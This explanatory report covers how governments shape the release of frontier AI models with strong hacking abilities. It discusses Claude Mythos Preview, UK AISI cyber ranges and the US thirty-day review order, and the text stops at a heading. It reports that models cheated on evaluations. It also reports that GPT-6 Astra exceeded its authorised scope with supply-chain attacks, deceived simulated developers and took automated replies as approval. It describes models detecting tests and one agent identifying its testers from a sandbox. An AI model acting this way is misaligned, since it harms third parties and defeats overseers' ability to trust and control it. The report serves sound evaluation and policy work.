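# How governments intervene in the release of advanced AI models over cybersecurity

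## Why the release of an AI model became a security question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can draft a contract, tutor a student and write software. Until 2026, the American companies that build these models largely decided for themselves when to release them. Then several models became good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, and governments began to influence when such models are released, who gets them and on what terms. Most of this intervention has taken place in the United States, home of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers most involved. The US government's methods have ranged from informal requests, through a voluntary review before release, to an export-control order.

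### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to turn a request into an answer. Releasing a model means deciding who may send it requests and who may have a copy of the file.

Developers usually expand access to a model in steps. The company's own staff use it first, followed by selected testers, typically outside specialists or government laboratories, who look for problems. Some developers then choose a staged release, giving the model to a small approved group before opening it to the public. Ordinary customers mostly get hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet, through a chat page or from their own software, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A developer can also publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

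A developer can end internal use, outside testing and hosted access by switching the model off. Because every request passes through the host's machines, the host can also monitor traffic, block some answers or close one customer's account. But it can't take back what the model has already produced, so a customer who got working attack code still has it after the account is closed.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove than a hosted model's, and that people can run it where no provider is watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and can't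 be reversed. A thief who stole a hosted model's weights could use them much as if they had been published, so governments also care about the physical and digital security of those weights.

### One flaw, two people looking for it

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. For 27 years it contained a bug that let a stranger crash any machine running it by connecting over the internet. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the bug worked.

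When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived. If the sender has sent pieces 1 to 20 and the receiver reports 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the sender records a gap at 11 to 14 and sends those pieces again. OpenBSD kept a list of such gaps. When a new report came in, it checked that the end of the reported range was valid, but not the start. This was normally harmless, but an attacker could report a start about two billion positions away from the real data, which made OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow. The start then appeared to be both below the gap and above everything received so far. As a result, OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

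The faulty code is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. It is a zero-day while the software's makers don't know about it. The crafted message that causes the crash is an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is the corrected code, which the makers publish and every user then has to install.

A criminal who found this flaw before OpenBSD's maintainers did could knock out firewalls until somebody worked out what he was doing. A maintainer who found it first could fix it with a patch, but the patch would also show anyone who read it where the mistake was. Turning a published fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, according to Carlini and colleagues, who found that an AI model could now do it faster and without help. Attackers can then use the exploit against any machine that its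 owner has not yet updated.

An AI model changes the race for both the maintainer and the criminal, who would type the same request to find a flaw. The Anthropic researchers found the OpenBSD flaw by giving the model the source code and a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The thousand runs together cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

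This is a problem for safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. If they block the request, they block the maintainer as well as the criminal. Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx said in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would let him scan files on his own machine but not code in online repositories, where his customers keep theirs. If the safeguards allow the request, the criminal benefits too. He may also try a jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces still sometimes works. A jailbreak is universal if it unlocks a wide range of forbidden help and narrow if it works only in a specific case, a distinction that later mattered in a dispute between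 Anthropic and the US government.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found the OpenBSD flaw, and said it would not sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Earlier models could also find flaws but were poor at exploiting them. In one test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two.

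Carlini and colleagues help explain the alarm. They report that Anthropic did not set out to train a hacking model. The model's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which suggests that any developer making a better programming model may end up with a hacking model too. Using it didn't require expertise either, since Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

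So Anthropic offered hosted access to a limited group under terms that restricted them to defensive work. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, joined Project Glasswing, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, and in October the company introduced three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

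The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, so that they could fix the most important systems before comparable models reached everyone. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can repair code before it ships. But they thought attackers might gain more in the short run if developers were careless about releases. The head start would be short, since other companies would catch up in six to eighteen months, according to Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was worried specifically by Mythos Preview's ability to turn single flaws into building blocks for an attack and then join them into a complete one.

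No law required any of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with the announcement, states in a footnote that the decision also did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders had reason to doubt Anthropic's claims, because the company sells these models and calling one too dangerous to release advertises its abilities. They could check very little at the time, since over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet and publishing them would have helped attackers. Only the OpenBSD flaw and a few others were public and repaired. Anthropic did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, so that it could later prove it had held them in April. It also hired outside contractors to review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating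 as the model in 89% of cases. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials. It found the model stronger than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. These results are evidence of a real advance, though a smaller one than the most frightening headlines implied.

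### Why officials took notice

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cited unnamed people, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had confirmed the meeting on television. Regulators class all the banks called as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one of them could endanger the wider financial system. The Bank of Canada met with Canadian lenders that Friday.

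The warning is more significant because it came while the administration and Anthropic were in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute.

Accounts differ on who decided to hold the model back. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to do so "until our officials have figured everything out". By Anthropic's account, the company made the decision itself after its own tests and feedback from early users, and Graham said it had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic acknowledged "ongoing discussions" with US officials but mentioned no agreement. A legal commentary, Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, describes the restricted rollout as a collaboration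 with the federal government. The difference matters because, if Hassett was right, the government had already shaped the release of a frontier model in April without an order, a statute or published terms.

### The earlier US position

The US government had asked about these capabilities before. President Biden's main act on AI, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of tests in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model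 trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

The order anticipated the concerns of 2026 fairly well. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, even if the developer had added safeguards. But the order only required developers of such models to report to the government, and it included no step at which an official could approve or delay a release.

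President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that those who build would succeed, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The hands-off policy lasted a little over a year. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. The order that set up voluntary review followed on 2 June. In comments to CyberScoop, Jordan Rae Kelly, a cyber official in Trump's first term, described the change as an education.

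Five US bodies appear repeatedly in the events that followed. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, advises the President on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across departments. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, gathers foreign communications and protects classified systems. Under the June order, its director decides which models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks and services such as power and water. The Commerce Department administers export controls on commercial technology. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026, evaluates frontier models.

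Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos Preview by the time the model became public. Will Loucks, a senior intelligence official at ONCD, said in July that attackers were moving through every stage of a break-in faster, and that speed and volume can be a threat even when the attacks are no more sophisticated than before. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator whose organisation shares threat information among companies, said the feared surge in attacks had not arrived by then. The organisation's members saw attackers using AI to work faster and at a slightly larger scale.

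### Misuse, and models that exceed their instructions

Governments intervene to address two dangers. The first is that a customer misuses a model, which has already happened with weaker systems. Axios reported that China had used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. In such cases the model does what its user wants, so the remedy is to control who can use it and what help they can get. Staged release, safeguards and customer checks are all ways to do this.

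The other danger is that a model acts beyond its instructions, with no malicious customer involved. Executive Order 14110 had also listed this danger, describing models that evade human control through deception. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control in any lasting way, but were improving at the relevant skills and more often behaved differently when they detected a test. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, which came after that cut-off, the best-behaved model it had trained, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so good at hacking. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to guard against damage to its own systems. Early internal versions passed the review but later took some problematic actions.

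Those staff had the model from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Delaying a launch keeps a model away from criminals, but it doesn't limit what the model might do on its developer's own network before release. To address that risk, officials would need to know what companies are running internally, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* still lists ways to inform them among its research priorities.

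## How governments test a model's hacking ability before release

To find out what an unreleased model can do, officials must either rely on its developer's account or test the model themselves. UK AISI has tested models for hacking ability since 2023 and publishes much of what it finds. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has far less money and had stopped publishing by August 2026. Few other governments are well equipped to run such tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries, found that most had better prepared their institutions than their capacity for technical evaluation.

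### Getting hold of the model

Companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily, so a test begins with an agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such agreements with both institutes. The practice predates the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. AISI lists two tests it ran jointly with its US counterpart in late 2024, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

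The developer gives the testers a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during development. The result depends on which checkpoint they test. Some weeks after AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it reported higher scores from a newer checkpoint of the same model. A low score for an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the released version will also score low.

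Testers usually want some of a model's safeguards turned off. Released models typically have classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests. If a classifier stopped the model halfway through a simulated attack, the testers couldn't tell whether it could have continued. OpenAI gives this as the reason AISI disabled the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. In the same test, AISI gave the model live internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* calls these conditions "deliberately permissive". In July 2026, some of the AI agents under test (models set up to carry out many steps on their own) acted against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed its security arrangements.

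### Single tasks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which come from hacking competitions. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to reach it. AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

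Small differences between models on these tests mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's later expert-level scores as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between AISI's two published scores for Mythos Preview.

AISI also uses single tasks to track progress over time. It labels each task with the time a human expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then calculates the task length that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

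By that point the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how long it can work on a problem. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models, even though the limit understates what a determined user could get from them. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

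Counting flags can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers also have to read how a model reached its answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, similarly told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake along the way.

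### Simulated networks

Breaking into a company takes a long series of steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole series. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem wrote that capture-the-flag exercises lack realism, complexity and anyone watching for an attack, among other things. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must work through from a starting point to a final goal.

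AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so testers can score partial progress. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the limit on single tasks, and were still improving when they reached 100 million.

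Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, although AISI had initially counted 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

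### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If it succeeds three times, one standard method gives a 95% range for its true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The method assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, *p*. The probability of exactly *k* successes in ten is then C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. If *p* were 6.7%, a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such experiments, and if *p* were 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5% of them.

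The range for 6 in 10 is 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap heavily. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. The counts on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer version is better, though its success on Cooling Tower suggests that it is. The counts certainly don't show whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse than the first version of Mythos Preview.

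The exact rate may not matter much for security, because an attacker can try again. At the bottom of the range, where each attempt has a 6.7% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts without being noticed would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. One complete run is enough to show that the model can do it. But the range reflects only random variation between attempts on the same simulated network, and doesn't indicate how the model would do on a real one.

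### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones simulation begins after the attacker has got in, contains weaknesses that AISI planted, and has no defenders. A real intruder could lose access by setting off an alarm, but the model faces no penalty for doing so. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to small, weakly defended networks. Sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and no catastrophe followed its launch, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence. This is a fair reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of harm, although the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that the tested version lacked.

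AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas and automated protection on its machines, and its designers did not plant a route for attackers to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

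On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut off by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the method above, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74%, so the luck of a few runs can't explain this result. The typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

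The network was still easier to attack than a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access than it had intended.

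There are also reasons to think the test understated the danger. Better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and AISI believes the models' abilities probably exceed what it saw. Many real networks are also less secure than the test network may have been, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

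Testing models on real products instead removes the doubt about planted weaknesses. The private evaluator Irregular set GPT-6 Astra security objectives against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, but the model solved none at the highest level, which suggests that it still could not compromise some targets in September.

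### Trying to break the safeguards

All these tests measure what a model can do if nothing stops it. Testers need separate experiments to find out whether customers could get the model to do these things. If a model can take over a company network but its filters block every request to do so, the public is fairly safe until someone finds a jailbreak, steals the weights or loosens the filters. A model that can't hack poses little danger of this kind even if anyone can get it to try.

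Specialists test safeguards by switching them on and trying to get round them. They record whether they succeeded, how long it took, and how much forbidden help the method unlocked. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found a way past every system it tested. But the time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

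Getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards took six hours, The Decoder reported. A configuration issue then prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's final fix. A general weakness of safeguard testing is that a developer can change its filters at any time, even after testing ends. But the model's underlying ability changes only when the developer changes the model or gives it better tools.

Testers can easily underestimate security flaws. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of misleading the AI agent and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the test came too late to inform the release.

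Both kinds of test tend to underestimate the risk, so officials can rely much more on a result that shows danger than on one that doesn't. A model that completes an attack in testing is clearly capable of it, but one that fails may have had too little time or poor tools. Similarly, if specialists break the safeguards in six hours, equally skilled attackers need no more time than that, but if the specialists give up after a week, someone else may still succeed.

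### Testing whether a model stays within its instructions

A model may also attack targets that nobody asked it to attack. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave it a security exercise in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked software outside the exercise. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches people by tampering with software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In the process, GPT-6 Astra used invented identities to deceive simulated developers.

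Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions don't fully explain its behaviour. It often asked permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

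OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model was flagged roughly half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise that rewards persistence. The hacking exercise seems more relevant to deciding whether to release a model with strong hacking skills, although it was run with the classifiers off and OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

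Both results also depend on whether the model could tell that it was in a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of its own result. A model that recognises a simulation might attack because it knows that nobody will get hurt, or behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, so the direction of the error is unknown. Such suspicion is realistic, since an agent in an earlier AISI experiment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite being confined to an isolated test environment.

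### What happens to the results

In Britain, a summary of the findings is usually published with success rates and caveats, but without instructions that an attacker could follow. The NCSC uses the findings to give advice, such as applying security updates within hours. In an open letter to business leaders, ministers cited AISI's work as an "independently verified" assessment of what current models can do.

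Test findings can be published after a model's release has begun. On 28 September, AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model. OpenAI may have known of the findings earlier, but in the meantime customers deciding whether to let the model act freely on their own systems did not have the published figures.

### The American testers

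In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to models with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. CAISI oversees a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which draws on several departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. This gives the testers expertise in weapons, biology and intelligence that a small technical office would lack.

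The government did not publish the agreements, name the tests that TRAINS would use, or explain what would follow from a bad result. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gives some idea of its methods. It used nine well-known public tests, in fields including cybersecurity, coding and science, and one test that CAISI had devised. In July CAISI and AISI assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it less capable than the leading American closed models.

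By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent head. The government had hired and dismissed one director within days in April, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. OpenAI, whose models are tested by the centre, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

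Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, which formally remains an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Supporters of closer ties argue that such ties could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. They have a point, since a tester with a tiny budget and no permanent head can easily go unheard, and a warning about a model is of little use if it doesn't reach the people deciding what to do about the release. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute unwelcome findings to please the technology industry, or make technical judgements political. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national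 security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The critics' worry is harder to dismiss because CAISI doesn't publish its methods and main results. If it did, outside researchers could notice when a conclusion didn't fit the evidence, whoever the staff reported to. Instead, the public has to trust the centre's independence, which an informal line to the White House puts in doubt. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. But AISI publishes success rates and limitations without giving such details, so protecting the methods doesn't require withholding everything.

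Private evaluators can fill only part of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent firms that vet their safety practices, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role this leaves for government testing. One reason government testing still matters is that companies can limit a private firm's access or stop using it. CAISSI's voluntary agreements expose it to some of the same pressure, but it can draw on classified knowledge and advise the officials who influence a release. Under the June order, however, the NSA makes the most consequential judgement.

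## The thirty-day review under the US order of June 2026

The June order is the closest the United States has to a standing procedure for reviewing AI models before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the White House published the text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns defending government networks and other important computer systems. Section 3 covers the review in a few hundred words. Officials put the working details in a separate framework, which they finished in August and kept private.

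### The text of Section 3

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers. They had to consult several other offices, including ONCD and the Commerce Department. That left Commerce in an advisory role, although its testing centre, CAISI, already had testing agreements with the main developers.

The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which any developer could calculate. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a direct test of hacking ability should identify dangerous models better. But a developer that can't see the test can't be sure in advance whether its model will qualify.

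The Director of the NSA decides whether each model passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Companies can't opt out of this part (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result. The order provides no appeal and gives companies no right they could enforce against the government in court. But the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, because the model is on the developer's servers. Once the model is on sale, the agency could test it as a customer.

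The review is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The company and the government also jointly choose the trusted partners, which get the model early. The order presents this early access as a way to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might benefit from covered models.

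The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy group, warned that the government could use its role in the choice against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. His worry was plausible because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon when Trump signed the order.

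Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite Section 3 as their authority for a licence, but the order's general provisions expressly preserve the powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes the disclaimer as a prohibition on licensing, which overstates its effect.

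The order also doesn't provide for the government to approve or reject a model. If government testers found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day, Section 3 would give them no power to postpone the release. They could warn the developer, try to persuade it to wait, or turn to another law.

### When the thirty days run

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Public release comes later, and the order does not limit how much later. News reports often describe the review as taking place in the 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, summarised the order as a request to share new models with the government before the public gets them, which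 is true but leaves out the release to trusted partners.

Suppose a company asks on 17 August whether its new model is covered, and the NSA Director decides on 1 September that it is. The company gives the government access that day, gives trusted partners access on 1 October and releases the model to the public on 12 November.

| Stage | Dates in the example | Length | Limit in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
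| NSA Director decides whether the model is covered | 17 August to 1 September | 15 days | None |
| Government has access before the partners | 1 September to 1 October | 30 days | 30 days at most |
| Trusted partners have access before the public | 1 October to 12 November | 42 days | None |

The process takes 87 days, and the order limits only 30 of them. Because 30 days is a maximum, a quicker company might give the government one week and its partners another. A slower one could keep its model with partners for months. Without any government timetable, Anthropic chose to wait nine weeks between giving partners Mythos Preview on 7 April and releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a modified version of Mythos Preview with added protections.

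A developer might also plan to skip the partner stage and release a model directly to the public. The order doesn't specify when the 30 days would begin in that case. Officials would presumably count back from the public launch, and the unpublished framework may clarify this.

### How ninety days became thirty

The idea took shape in late April, when ONCD met with technology and cybersecurity companies and separately with trade groups. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments would use. The same week, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for new models.

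Officials disagreed about how strict the review should be. Axios reported that some wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. Tom's Hardware cited reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials compared their plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States.

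The spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). The order largely settled this in the spy agencies' favour, since the NSA helps to build the test and its director makes the decision. Soon after the order, reports emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, as the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes.

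By 21 May the White House had a draft ready and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump publicly explained that he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

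Twelve days later he signed almost the same text in private. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it. The signed order allowed 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. The draft also required the agencies to consult the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, while the signed order routed this consultation through the Commerce Secretary.

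Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because practically the same document took effect. BGR is a lobbying firm, but his reading fits the text, since the government still sets the threshold and helps choose the partners.

The cut could still matter a good deal to a developer. In the example above, a full 90 days of government access would have moved the public launch from 12 November to 11 January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that even six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

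### The NSA as reviewer and customer

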